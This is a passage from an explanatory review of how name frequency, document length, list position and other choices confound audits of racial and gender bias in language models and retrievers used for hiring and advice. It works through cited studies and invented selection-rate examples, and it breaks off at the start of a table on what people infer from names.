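| Document | Embedding | Size | Dot product with query | Cosine with query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
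| Long | (1.4, 1.4) | 1.98 | 1.40 | 0.71 |

The dot product ranks the long document first, and the cosine ranks the short one first.

This explains why a dot-product model might score long documents higher, but not why a cosine model would score short ones higher. Cosine ignores the size of an embedding, so length should not affect the score unless it also affects the embedding's direction. In the example, the short document has the higher cosine only because the long document's embedding points further away from the query's.

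The preference for short documents also varies among cosine models. In *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers*, Ni, Qu and colleagues (2021) trained four, ranging from 110 million to 4.8 billion parameters. On six datasets, the larger models retrieved longer documents. On the online arguments, the largest model retrieved documents about twice as long as the smallest model did. On the COVID-19 papers, however, the largest model retrieved much shorter documents than the others did. An auditor therefore can't infer which lengths a model prefers from its use of cosine similarity alone.

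A preference for longer or shorter documents is not always a mistake. Human judges rated longer documents as more relevant in some of Thakur and colleagues' datasets and shorter ones in others. The dot-product model did much better than the cosine model on the COVID-19 papers, but worse on most of the other datasets.

### Adding text to the same answer

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length more directly. They wrote 250 questions, each answered by a single sentence in a Wikipedia article. They compared a model's score for that sentence alone with its score for the sentence followed by other text from the article. For the question of which series "Lost Verizon" belongs to, the short document stated only that it is an episode of *The Simpsons*, while the long one also described the broadcast date and the plot.

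Both documents answered the question equally well, but the models gave significantly higher scores to the short ones. The researchers measured this with a paired t-test:

t = (average difference in score) / (standard error of that average)

With 250 pairs, an average difference of only 0.12 standard deviations of the differences is enough to give a significant t of 1.97 (1.97/√250 ≈ 0.12). The test therefore shows that the preference for short documents was consistent, but the preference could still be small.

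Fayyaz and colleagues attribute this preference to a "pollution effect". The models compress a whole document into one embedding, and unrelated text pulls that embedding away from the answer. This could explain why length would change an embedding's direction, which the explanation based on size does not. They also found that scores fell as documents got longer even though they used the dot product, so any advantage from a larger embedding was evidently too small to make up for the added text.

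They examined 60 retrieval errors and identified a long document as a problem in 33. In a harder test, they paired a short document that repeated the subject's name but lacked the answer with a longer one that contained the answer among eight unrelated sentences. Eight models preferred the document with the answer in only 0.4 to 8.0 percent of cases. But repeating the name and mentioning it early also favored the short document, so length may account for only part of this failure. *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) later included the preference for short documents among the four biases in its tests of programs that rewrite search queries.

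The extra text in these tests was irrelevant to the question, whereas a longer résumé usually describes more experience, some of it relevant to the job. The parts that match the job description may raise the résumé's score, and the parts that don't may lower it. These tests therefore don't show that hiring models generally penalize long résumés.

Length can also affect the measured similarity between documents. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words and measured the average cosine similarity between comments cut to the same length.

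| Model | Cut to 10 words | Cut to 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE | 0.452 | 0.612 |

In BGE and DeBERTa, the embeddings of longer texts pointed in more similar directions. In mpnet, the average similarity stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend. BGE and mpnet differed even though both, unlike DeBERTa, were built to compare sentences.

### How length can dilute a name

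Consider the text "Kevin Williams, secondary school teacher", and suppose that each word and the comma is one token. The name then makes up two of the six tokens. In a simplified model that averages the embeddings of all the tokens, a text of n tokens with a name of k tokens has the embedding

(k/n) × (average of the name's tokens) + (1 − k/n) × (average of the other tokens)

The name has a weight of 33 percent in the six-token text but only 0.17 percent in a text of 1,154 tokens, the average length of Wilson and Caliskan's résumés. Changing the name would therefore move the embedding of a résumé of that length 1/192 as far as it would move the embedding of the six-token text.

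Real models need not follow this average. Four of the six main retrievers that Fayyaz and colleagues tested use the representation of one special token, which gathers information from the whole text, instead of averaging tokens. The name can have any amount of influence on that representation.

Even in models that average token embeddings, a name can affect the embeddings of other tokens, as it seems to have done in Kong's profiles. The name's position may matter too. Fayyaz and colleagues found that a sentence containing the answer raised a document's score more when it came at the beginning than when it came later, and Wilson and Caliskan put the name at the beginning of each résumé. The name may therefore have had much more influence than its share of the tokens suggests.

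A name's effect on selection depends on how much it changes the score compared with the other differences between documents. Suppose White names add 0.002 to a résumé's score on average, and the scores within each group follow a normal distribution. The table shows the selection rates if a model picks the top tenth from equal numbers of résumés with White and Black names.

| Standard deviation of scores within each group | White names selected | Black names selected |
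|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.004 | 14.2% | 5.8% |

The name has the same effect on the score in both rows, but the gap in selection is larger in the second because the documents are more alike. A small advantage therefore moves more of them past the cut-off. Cutting résumés to almost nothing could make them more alike, and an audit would then find more bias even if the name's effect on the score stayed the same.

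### Résumés reduced to a name and a job title

Wilson and Caliskan tested the effect of length by cutting their résumés to just the name and the job title. They then repeated the tests for race and gender, using the White names that were more frequent than the Black ones. The table gives the percentage of the 27 tests with each result.

| Result | Full résumé | Name and title only |
|---|---|---|
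| Men's names preferred | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| Women's names preferred | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| No significant gender difference | 37.0% | 14.8% |
| White names preferred | 85.1% | 62.9% |
| Black names preferred | 8.6% | 33.3% |
| No significant racial difference | 6.3% | 3.8% |

According to the paper, shorter résumés produce more bias. For gender, the share of tests with a significant difference rose from 63 to 85.2 percent. For race, the share was already high and rose only from 93.7 to 96.2 percent. The gaps between the groups' selection rates also grew for both race and gender, as expected from dilution.

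Removing the résumé text reversed some preferences, whereas it should have strengthened the existing ones if a long résumé merely diluted the name. The number of tests that favoured men stayed at 14, while the number that favoured women rose from three to nine. White names led in 17 tests, down from 23, and Black names led in nine. At least five of those nine had significantly favoured White names when the résumés were complete.

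The short résumés produced more bias when measured by the number of tests with a significant difference, but less when measured by how consistently those differences favoured the same group. The number of tests favouring men minus the number favouring women fell from 11 to 5, and the equivalent figure for White and Black names fell from about 21 to 8.

Dilution alone can't explain a change of direction. With so little else in the text, the models may have responded more to how well a name seemed to fit a particular job title. The average similarity scores give this some support, since they depended heavily on the occupation. With short résumés, Black names scored higher for teachers, accountants, human resources workers and miscellaneous sales workers, while White names scored higher for chief executives. With full résumés, Black names scored higher only for miscellaneous managers.

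The experiment can't test this explanation because removing the text both gave the name a larger share of the document and removed the qualifications that distinguished one accountant from another. The models could no longer rank the more experienced applicant higher on that basis, so names could affect the ranking more even if length itself had no effect.

The change in length was also far greater than the differences between real résumés. Employers rarely choose between applicants who have submitted only a name and a job title, and comparing these extremes does not show how bias would differ between a one-page résumé and a two-page one. Wilson and Caliskan leave realistic variation in length to future work.

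Newer research has also had trouble isolating length. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used a language model to lengthen and shorten résumés. One set of instructions added three bullet points to every job or cut each job description to one sentence. Another added a summary of the applicant's teaching philosophy or removed whole sections about experience. The study concluded that it could be reasonable to prefer the longer versions because they contain more information. A third set changed only the wordiness of each bullet point, expanding it into two long sentences or shortening it to five words. This comes closer to changing length alone, although a five-word bullet point may still leave out something an employer would want to know.

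### Résumé length in recent chat models

Small differences in length seem to have little effect on the decisions of newer chat models. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They made 40 versions of each of 100 résumés without names, adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggest a particular ethnicity and gender in Singapore. Some groups' additions were slightly longer than others', so the researchers checked whether length was related to the outcome.

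In direct comparisons, a model chose between a résumé with the added section and the same résumé without it, and the win rate counted a tie as half a win. In separate evaluations, the model scored each résumé from 1 to 100. The table gives the correlations between both outcomes and the number of characters in the résumé.

| Outcome | Average correlation | Range across 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | −0.020 | −0.198 to 0.118 |
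| Score | −0.109 | −0.156 to −0.036 |

Win rates did not consistently favor long or short résumés. Every model gave slightly lower scores to longer résumés, but a correlation of −0.109 means length accounts for only about 1.2 percent of the variation. The strongest correlation in the study, −0.198 for GPT-5.2's win rates, corresponds to 3.9 percent.

Tan and colleagues conclude that length is unlikely to explain the order in which the models ranked the groups. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose one group's résumés are longer than another's by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the correlation of −0.109 reflects a direct effect of length, the longer résumés would score lower by

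0.109 × 0.2 = 0.022 standard deviations

This difference is very small, but it could still matter when a model gives many applicants nearly the same score and an employer shortlists only those with the highest score. The correlation for scores may reflect differences between the 100 original résumés, which were for different jobs, as well as the length of the added sections.

These results provide little evidence about dilution, because the correlations show whether longer résumés did better or worse overall, not whether the gap between groups was smaller among them. To test for dilution, the researchers would have had to compare the gap in short résumés with the gap in long ones.

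### When length can create a group difference

If an auditor signals a group by adding text, or compares documents that different people wrote, the groups' documents may differ in length, and that difference can confound the comparison.

In Tan and colleagues' experiment, for example, the groups' résumés differed only slightly in length, but every version with an added section was longer than the original. On average, the versions for all four ethnic groups won more than half of their comparisons with the original, whether the job was in a male-dominated, female-dominated or neutral occupation. An auditor who looked at just one group might conclude that the models favoured it, when they generally favoured résumés with the extra section.

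Even a single added line can have a large effect. In a smaller test, the researchers added only a list of languages. With GPT-5 mini, the version that suggested a Chinese applicant had a win rate of 89.0 percent against the original, and the least successful version still had about 76 percent. This is probably not a preference for length itself, because speaking another language is useful in many jobs. Comparing the groups with each other is therefore safer than comparing them with a résumé that has no such line. Here, the gap of 13 percentage points between the most and least successful versions is better evidence of a difference between groups than either win rate.

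Liu and Shu describe a case where length produced most of an apparent group difference. An earlier study by Liu compared conservatives and liberals on two Reddit forums and found that conservatives' comments became more alike after late 2022, relative to their previous trend, while liberals' comments changed far less. The study measured this with the average cosine similarity between DeBERTa embeddings, which rises with comment length. Conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, which made them seem increasingly diverse. When the shrinking stopped, so did this apparent trend, and the change looked like a sudden move towards uniformity.

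To see how much of the result came from length, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, whatever its topic, author or date. This reproduced 81 percent of the difference between the two groups. When they compared only comments of similar length, the difference was no longer significant in any of the three models. The study measured how alike people's comments are, but an auditor who compares real résumés could also mistake an effect of length for a difference between groups if one group tends to write longer résumés.

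Names could also affect the length of what a model writes. Some employers have a model summarize each résumé before a recruiter or another model judges it, so a longer summary for one group might influence the decision. *Bias in the Tails* tested whether names affect summary length, using four models and 928,568 summaries of résumés that differed only in the name. The largest difference in average length between any two groups ranged from 0.23 tokens in GPT-4o mini and Gemma to 0.71 in Qwen, for summaries that averaged between 85 and 119 tokens. These differences were statistically significant because the sample was so large, but too small to matter in practice. However, the instructions required exactly four sentences, so names might affect length more when the instructions don't limit it.

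## How large are these effects beside other choices in an audit?

In recent audits, name frequency and document length seem to matter less than several other choices, such as which model to test, where to list a candidate, and whether to signal a group with a name or in some other way. This comparison is mostly indirect, because hardly any of these audits measured name frequency. The effects also depend on the kind of system. Almost any change in the text strongly affects how embedding models rank résumés, while recent chat models usually give the same answer when the name changes.

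### Line breaks, typing errors and other names

Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Who Does the Giant Number Pile Like Best*, the first version of the study by Seshadri and colleagues, measured how often a small change pushes a résumé out of the top results:

exclusion = (number of the top n résumés that drop out after the change) / n

If two of the top five résumés drop out, the exclusion is 40 percent. When the researchers changed the name on a top-five résumé to one associated with a different gender or race, the résumé dropped out of the top five 46 percent of the time on average.

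Changes unrelated to demographics also had large effects. Replacing line breaks with spaces pushed 28 percent of the computer-generated résumés and 15 percent of a second set of real ones out of the selection, averaged over four models and three cut-offs. Changing the gender of the name pushed out 32 and 25 percent, respectively. Names usually had the largest effect, followed by spacing and then ten typing errors, but in Mistral's model spacing mattered more than names.

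Changing a name to another from the same group and the same band of corpus frequency made about as many résumés drop out as changing it to a name from a different group. Unless the bands were very wide, neither group nor frequency can explain the dropouts after same-group changes, so the cause must have been something about the individual names, such as their spelling or how they split into tokens.

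A model that reacts to any change in a résumé can have a high exclusion rate without being biased. Such a model should exclude men's résumés given women's names as often as women's résumés given men's names. Mistral's model excluded the men's résumés 63 percent of the time and the women's 28 percent, which suggests a real preference for men's names on top of its sensitivity to any change. The two rates differed by more than 5 percentage points in 26 of 48 such comparisons, although chance could have produced some of the smaller differences.

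In Kong's professional profiles, changing the name altered a search model's score by an average of 11.4 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for changing a number.

### Rating, ranking and position in a list

An earlier benchmark by Martin Lukk had language models allocate charitable aid. The models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalized some of these applicants when ranking requests side by side. If this reversal were common, it could explain much of the disagreement between audits. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for it in their audit of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked the models for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes or no, or a ranking of four candidates.

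The researchers did not find a reversal like Lukk's. In hiring, the gap between Black and White applicants differed between rating and ranking by only 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. None of the twelve such comparisons was significant. Because the interval included a reversal as large as Lukk's, the researchers added 12,000 ranked candidates in hiring. They could then rule out a ranking penalty for Black applicants of more than about 0.052 places. The largest penalty in Lukk's benchmark, for Asian applicants, was 0.067 places.

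The paper's subtitle nevertheless states that "instrument effects rival demographic bias". *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* interprets this as the difference between rating and ranking, but it refers to the effect of a candidate's position in the list. The first of four candidates gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic difference in the same data was 0.049. The estimates are too imprecise to show that position matters more than race or gender, but it seems to matter at least as much.

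Position did not distort the racial comparison, because each race appeared equally often in each position. If the White candidate had always come first, the advantage of coming first would have looked like a preference for White applicants. A balanced design removes the average effect of position, as it does with document length.

Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed ties. The models always ranked the four applications equally when they differed only in the name, and also when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. A model that has to put identical applications in order may rank them by position, which would explain why one model picked the first name about 96 percent of the time in the 300,000 forced choices between names.

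*Beyond the Name* (2026), which tested résumés without names, found that the models' choices between two candidates depended heavily on the order in which the candidates appeared and on whether the models had to pick one. When the models instead scored résumés on a 100-point scale, any difference common to the minority groups was smaller than 0.13 points.

### How much could frequency add?

Vohra and Ravikiran did not report how often the names they used occur in text, but their results give a rough limit on the effect of frequency. Names within a group differ in frequency, so if frequency mattered much, some names should have done noticeably better than others from the same group. The estimated spread between names was only 0.004 standard deviations of the outcome.

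Suppose that the frequencies of names within a group typically vary by a factor of ten. A tenfold difference in frequency could then change the outcome by no more than about 0.004 standard deviations. If one group's names were twenty times as frequent as another's, as in the most unequal comparison in Wilson and Caliskan's audit, frequency would add at most

0.004 × log₁₀(20) ≈ 0.005 standard deviations

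This limit is about a tenth of the largest demographic difference and a twentieth of the position effect. It is approximate because the audit had just five names for each combination of race and gender, which makes the spread hard to estimate. It also applies to these chat models and not to embedding models, where a single name can matter much more.

Length had little effect on recent chat models either, accounting for about 1 percent of the variation in scores in Tan and colleagues' tests.

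Individual names can still produce an apparent group difference. The pain study had models assess the pain of patients who differed only in race and gender, which were either stated directly or signalled by a name. In its first experiment, with two names per group, Gemma 3 12B rated every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. Nearly all of this difference came from one White man's name, Greg Baker. The other patients' ratings were 0.133 points higher than his on a scale from 0 to 10, but only 0.010 points higher than those of the second White man, Todd Walsh.

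The study also measured how often a model changed its answer when only the random seed changed. In the larger experiment, changing both the seed and the patient's identity raised that rate by a median of only half a percentage point. None of the 1,386 comparisons between patients was significant after correction.

The model and its settings mattered far more than differences between patients. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated pain 0.35 to 0.38 points higher with reasoning on, while the largest difference between patients on the same set of cases was 0.17 points. For a White man, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6 percent to 93 percent, depending on the model and its settings.

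An average over many cases can also hide a large difference in one of them. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested 80 versions of each résumé with Indian names and found no overall difference associated with the name. But for an orthopaedic surgeon job, DeepSeek gave Rahul Damor 30 points and Rahul Tiwari 70. The study classes Damor as a surname of India's Scheduled Castes or Tribes, which have historically faced discrimination. Damor is probably also much rarer than Tiwari, and a single pair can't show whether caste, rarity or chance produced the difference.

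### Other ways to signal the same group

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names with other demographic cues in 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, using Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. Some prompts began with a note giving the user's name, some with a note stating the user's group, such as "User is a Black male", and some with an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from that group. For race, the researchers also translated requests into African American English.

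They measured how much each cue changed the answer to each request, compared with using no cue, and then correlated these changes across requests for pairs of cues. Different kinds of cue for the same race had an average correlation of 0.66, while the same kind of cue for Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98. The kind of cue therefore affected the pattern of changes more than race did.

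Both correlations are probably too high, because the researchers measured every change against the same no-cue answers, and chance variation in those answers affects both sides of a comparison. The difference between 0.66 and 0.98 is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

The direction of bias also depended on the cue. In eight of the study's nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least two cues showed racial gaps in opposite directions. An auditor who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues 32 percent of the time for race and 23 percent for gender. Most of the disagreement came from dialect and earlier conversations. Names usually showed little or no gap. The gaps were modest, with the ratio of Black to White outcomes ranging from 0.92 to 1.08.

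Length is one of several things that change with the cue. The average request had 42 words without a cue, 48 with a name, and 182 or 288 with an earlier conversation, depending on the conversation's source. The conversations also made the text harder to read, by about five school grades in one source. For legal advice from Llama, each additional grade went with a fall of 2.3 percentage points in the share of "yes" answers, so five grades correspond to a fall of more than 11 points, compared with a difference of 1.5 points between Black and White cues. Reading difficulty may not have caused the change in answers, because the conversations also differed in topic and tone.

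Tonneau and colleagues' three lists of 200 first names each also provide an accidental test of frequency. The White names on one list include Adam, Karen and Paul, while those on another include Athanasios, Bethanne and Tzvi, which must be far rarer. The Black names on that second list, such as Willie, Elijah and Cleveland, are probably more common than its White ones. Yet the lists changed the answers in almost the same way, with an average correlation of 0.99, and none produced much of a racial gap. A similar change in name frequency reversed the result of Wilson and Caliskan's audit, but it had no obvious effect here.

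This is only weak evidence that frequency doesn't matter. A correlation would not reveal a small change that was the same for every request, and the researchers did not count how often the names occur. The models may also have made little use of the names. When asked to guess a user's race, GPT-5.2 identified between 9 and 36 percent of the users with Black names as Black, depending on the list. Llama identified 5 to 11 percent, and OLMo identified none.

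### Could frequency explain the change between model generations?

In Gao and colleagues' audit, only GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names. Nine of the thirteen later models favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 percentage points, although the two smallest gaps are not statistically significant after correction for the number of models. Every model received the same instructions, names from the same lists, and four pairs of profiles for each of 6,006 job postings.

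Since the names came from the same lists, a change in their frequency can't explain the change in results. The effect of frequency could still differ between models. In simplified form,

gap in model m = gₘ + fₘ × D

where a positive gap favours White names. Here gₘ is the model's response to race, D is how much more frequent the White names are on a logarithmic scale, and fₘ is how strongly the model favours frequent names. D is about the same for every model, but fₘ may not be.

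Gao and colleagues do not report how common the names in their audit are, but the White names are probably more common. If GPT-3.5 favoured common names and later models did not, the White advantage would shrink or disappear. But frequency could put Black names ahead only if the later models favoured rare names, and there is little evidence that they do. In the 300,000 forced choices, more popular names did better in every model, though only barely in Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest gap in favour of Black names in Gao and colleagues' audit. So frequency might explain part of the decline in the White advantage, but it is unlikely to explain the reversal.

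Token counts complicate the comparison because the tokenizers examined in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* keep different names as single tokens. The same name may therefore be one token in one of Gao and colleagues' models and several in another.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training methods changed the direction of the bias. That is plausible, but their only evidence about models from 2023 is GPT-3.5, whose answer was yes for 91 percent of the candidates. The later models also differ widely from one another. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B both came out in July 2024, but their gaps in favour of Black names were 0.61 and 3.01 points respectively.

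The size of the gap also doesn't show how often the name changed a decision. The table gives figures for four of the models, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Pairs with different answers | Share of these where only the Black name got a yes | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.8% | 31.7% | 2.12 for White names |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.2% | 59.9% | 3.01 for Black names |
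| GPT-oss-120b | 11.7% | 50.7% | 0.16 for Black names (not significant) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.3% | 64.7% | 0.67 for Black names |

GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in more than one in nine pairs but favoured neither race. Gemma rarely gave different answers, but when it did, it favoured the Black name more consistently than Llama did. GPT-oss-120b's different answers could come from features of individual names, including their frequency, or from random variation. Gao and colleagues used a setting meant to give the same answer every time, but hosted models can still vary, and the paper does not report how often repeating a request changed the answer.

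Their data would allow a more direct test of name frequency. A researcher could check whether, within each race, common names got more yes answers than rare ones, first in GPT-3.5 and then in the later models.

### What recent audits report about their names

The table compares audits from 2025 and 2026. "Length balanced" means the compared groups had the same documents except for the name or label.

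| Audit | Names | Frequency matched between groups? | Length balanced? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant | 100 first names per group | No, only within groups | Yes | The most favoured group depended on the model |
| Tonneau and colleagues | 50 first names per group on each of three lists | Not reported | Yes for names, not between kinds of cue | Little or no racial gap with names, but other cues disagreed |
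| Gao and colleagues | Number not reported | Not reported | Yes | One model favoured White names, nine favoured Black names, four showed no significant gap |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 full names per group | Not reported | Yes | None of 36 planned comparisons significant |
| *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* | 2 full names or 10 first names per group | Not reported | Yes | None of 1,386 comparisons significant |
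| Keita and colleagues | 670 to 1,452 full names per group | No matching described | No, other wording also differed | Salary estimates 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher for men |
| *Bias in the Tails* | 40 first names per group | No, but very rare names excluded | Yes | Average summary length differed by less than one token |

None of these audits describes matching names between groups on corpus frequency.

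Excluding very rare names, as *Bias in the Tails* did, removes the most extreme cases but still allows one group's names to be much more common than another's. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) instead used the 100 most popular names in each group. This makes the names equally typical of their groups, but not equally frequent. Because White Americans are a much larger group, their hundredth most popular name probably belongs to far more people than the hundredth among Black Americans. This method is therefore closer to proportional frequency matching than to exact matching.

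## Should an audit remove the effect of name frequency?

Whether an audit should remove the effect of name frequency depends on what the auditor wants to know. If the question is whether a model responds to the race or gender that a name suggests, the names have to be equally frequent, because otherwise a response to rarity could look like a response to race. The difference in frequency should stay in if the auditor wants to know whether real applicants from different groups fare differently. If a model gives lower scores to rare names and Black applicants are more likely to have them, name frequency is one reason Black applicants get lower scores.

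### One gap, two answers

Suppose a model screens a large number of applicants with equally good résumés. The table gives invented selection rates.

| Group | Selected, common names | Selected, rare names | Share with a common name | Selected overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 60% | 50% | 80% | 58% |
| Black applicants | 56% | 46% | 20% | 48% |

The overall rates are averages weighted by the mix of names:

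White: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58

Black: 0.2 × 56 + 0.8 × 46 = 48

The two groups' selection rates differ by 10 percentage points, but by only 4 points among applicants whose names are equally common. The other 6 points arise because more applicants in the group with the higher selection rate have common names. A common name raises the selection rate by 10 points in either group, and the share of applicants who have one is 60 percentage points higher in that group, which adds 0.6 × 10 = 6 points to the gap.

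An auditor who matches names exactly on frequency would report a gap of 4 points, and one whose names reflect the applicants would report 10. Both figures are correct, but it would be a mistake to cite the 10 points as the model's response to race or the 4 points as the whole disadvantage of Black applicants.

If the racial gap itself depends on name frequency, there is no single correct figure for how much of the total gap frequency explains. Suppose the model selected only 42 percent of Black applicants with rare names. The gap would then be 4 points among common names and 8 among rare ones, and the total would be 13.2. Averaged over the White applicants' mix of common and rare names, the gap at equal frequency would be 4.8 points, leaving 8.4 explained by the difference in name frequency. Averaged over the Black applicants' mix, it would be 7.2 points, leaving 6.

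### The case for holding frequency fixed

An audit that uses names to study racial discrimination assumes that people respond to the race a name suggests and not to something else about the name, which *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names* calls the excludability assumption. The paper defends the practice with an audit that used many different names, and with public records of the socioeconomic status and political resources that each name could signal. A human reader might infer these things about a person, but a language model could respond to a name's frequency without inferring anything about the person, so evidence from human readers is not enough to show that the assumption holds for models.

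Researchers who study people can sometimes rule out an unwanted inference by adding information. *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry* gives the example of a 2011 experiment by Butler and Broockman on state legislators, who might guess a letter-writer's party from the writer's race. Butler and Broockman held the writer's stated party constant to see whether any racial difference remained. An auditor can't do the same for name frequency, because adding information to a résumé doesn't change how common the name is.

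Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, give a theoretical reason to isolate the response to race. Researchers cannot assign race at random, and controlling for features that race has already affected may remove part of the effect they want to measure. Greiner and Rubin recommend studying the effect of perceived race instead. That effect begins when the decision-maker perceives a person's race, so researchers can safely control for anything settled earlier, such as an applicant's education. In an audit of a language model, the effect begins when the model processes the name. Any effect of the name's frequency begins at the same moment and comes from the same string of letters, so researchers need to handle it separately.

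Separating the effects of race and name frequency can also help a developer choose the right repair. In the invented example, the model selects 50 percent of White applicants with rare names and 56 percent of Black applicants with common ones. An auditor who described the whole gap as a preference for White applicants would miss this, and might lead the developer to the wrong repair. Training the model to ignore racial associations could remove 4 points of the gap and leave the other 6. An and Rudinger similarly note that if token count were the main cause of unequal treatment, this might suggest technical solutions.

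### The case for leaving it in

An and Rudinger also point out that such a discovery would not by itself resolve the fairness concern. Because token count is correlated with race, they conclude that systems will keep treating disadvantaged groups unfairly unless developers address both. The same reasoning applies to frequency.

The economists Bohren, Hull and Imas make a more general version of this argument in *Systemic Discrimination* (2022). They distinguish direct discrimination, which is different treatment based on group membership itself, from total discrimination, which is any disparity between equally qualified people from different groups. The difference between the two is systemic discrimination. It arises when discrimination elsewhere has changed something the decision-maker looks at, such as a test score or a recommendation letter. A researcher who holds that feature fixed removes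 the systemic part from the measurement.

They illustrate this with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power required a high school diploma for transfers within the company. The rule was the same for everyone, so a comparison of Black and White employees with the same schooling would have found no discrimination. But fewer Black employees had diplomas, partly because of discrimination in schools, and the diploma had no bearing on whether someone could do the jobs.

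Bohren and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state what they mean by "equally qualified". People can reasonably disagree about whether the definition should include education, since a diploma is sometimes evidence of skill. No sensible definition would include name frequency, because how often a name occurs in web text is not evidence of an applicant's ability. An auditor can hold frequency fixed to learn how a model produces a gap, but that does not justify the part of the gap that disappears.

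Bohren and colleagues also designed an experiment that measures both parts. They asked hiring managers to rate résumés for entry-level jobs from 1 to 10. The first set had White names and the work experience typical of White applicants in an earlier audit that had found discrimination. The second had Black names and the same experience. The third had Black names and the lesser experience that Black applicants would have after facing that discrimination. Ratings for the third set were about 20 percent of a standard deviation lower than those for the first. The difference between the first two sets was small and not significant, so nearly all of the gap came from work experience. The gap appeared even though the managers knew about the earlier discrimination and how it had affected the résumés.

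In the published version, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) report two field experiments, one of which shows how racial discrimination can accumulate over several rounds of hiring.

An auditor of language models could use the same design for name frequency. In the invented example, the selection rate would be 58 percent for White names in their usual mix of common and rare names, 54 percent for Black names in that same mix, and 48 percent for Black names in their own mix. Of the 10-point gap, 4 points remain when frequency is equal and 6 come from the difference in mix.

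The parallel with *Griggs* is imperfect, because a minority's smaller size would make its names rarer even without discrimination. Unequal coverage in books and on the web may add to the difference. It is therefore debatable whether the 6 points should count as systemic discrimination, but they are still a disadvantage that the model creates among equally qualified applicants and that the employer could avoid.

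Leaving frequency uncorrected is also not enough to show how real applicants fare. Auditors choose names that strongly suggest one race, but many Black Americans don't have such a name, as Wolfe and Caliskan's small sample of Black names suggests. A Black applicant called Michael, for example, has a common name that doesn't clearly signal race. An audit with forty distinctively Black names could therefore overstate the average disadvantage of Black applicants, even if it measured the effect of those names perfectly. To estimate the average, the auditor would need to use names in proportion to how often applicants have them. The audit would still leave out any differences between the groups' résumés.

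### Race as a bundle of traits

Holding name frequency fixed assumes that frequency can be separated from race. *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2025), lecture slides by Wasow and Sen, quotes a well-known objection to any study of the effects of race: "No causation without manipulation." A researcher can't change a person's race and leave everything else the same.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, respond that race is a bundle of elements, some of which researchers can vary. The elements include skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status, according to a Vox summary that Wasow (2015) quotes in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox*. Sen and Wasow describe two designs that follow from this view. Researchers can expose a decision-maker to a racial cue and measure the response, or they can compare members of the same group who differ in one element.

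A name-substitution audit is an example of exposure to a cue. Comparing common and rare names within one race is an example of the within-group design, and it measures the effect of frequency without comparing races. In the invented example, this effect is 10 points among both Black applicants (56 − 46) and White applicants (60 − 50).

Sen and Wasow defend causal research on race by treating race as a bundle of elements, but this view also limits what an audit can show. If status, neighbourhood and language are part of race, an auditor who held all of them fixed would have little of race left to study. The auditor therefore has to decide which elements count as race and which are confounds. An essay in Phenomenal World (2020) goes further, arguing that researchers who try to measure how much of an inequality is due to race cannot avoid such judgements with any experimental design or statistical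 method.

Frequency seems easier to set aside than status. It is a number that auditors can at least estimate, and each racial group has both common and rare names. Few people would say that the number of times a name occurs on the web is part of what race means. But a name's frequency depends on the size of the group:

people with a name ≈ size of the group × share of the group with that name

With the population figures that Wilson and Caliskan used, a million Americans include about 755,000 White and 136,000 Black people. If one in 1,000 Black Americans has a certain name, that makes 136 people per million. A White name that is just as popular within its own group belongs to 755. To find a White name with only 136 bearers, the auditor has to choose one that about one in 5,550 White Americans has. (This ignores people outside the group who have the name, and assumes that texts mention people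 of both races equally often.)

When two groups differ in size, their names can be equally frequent or equally typical of their groups, but not both. Matching names exactly on frequency therefore pairs an ordinary Black name with an unusual White one, and the unusual name may suggest a different age or social class.

### What people and models read into a name

*AgentFairBench*, the benchmark of hiring, lending and triage decisions, includes a small test of what people infer from its names. Ten volunteers rated thirty names, five for each combination of three racial groups and two genders, without seeing any profile. They identified the intended race every time and the intended gender in 97.3 percent of ratings. The table gives some of their other impressions, with familiarity and ease of pronunciation on five-point scales.

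| Names | Read as lower status | Read as foreign-born | Familiarity | Ease of pronunciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
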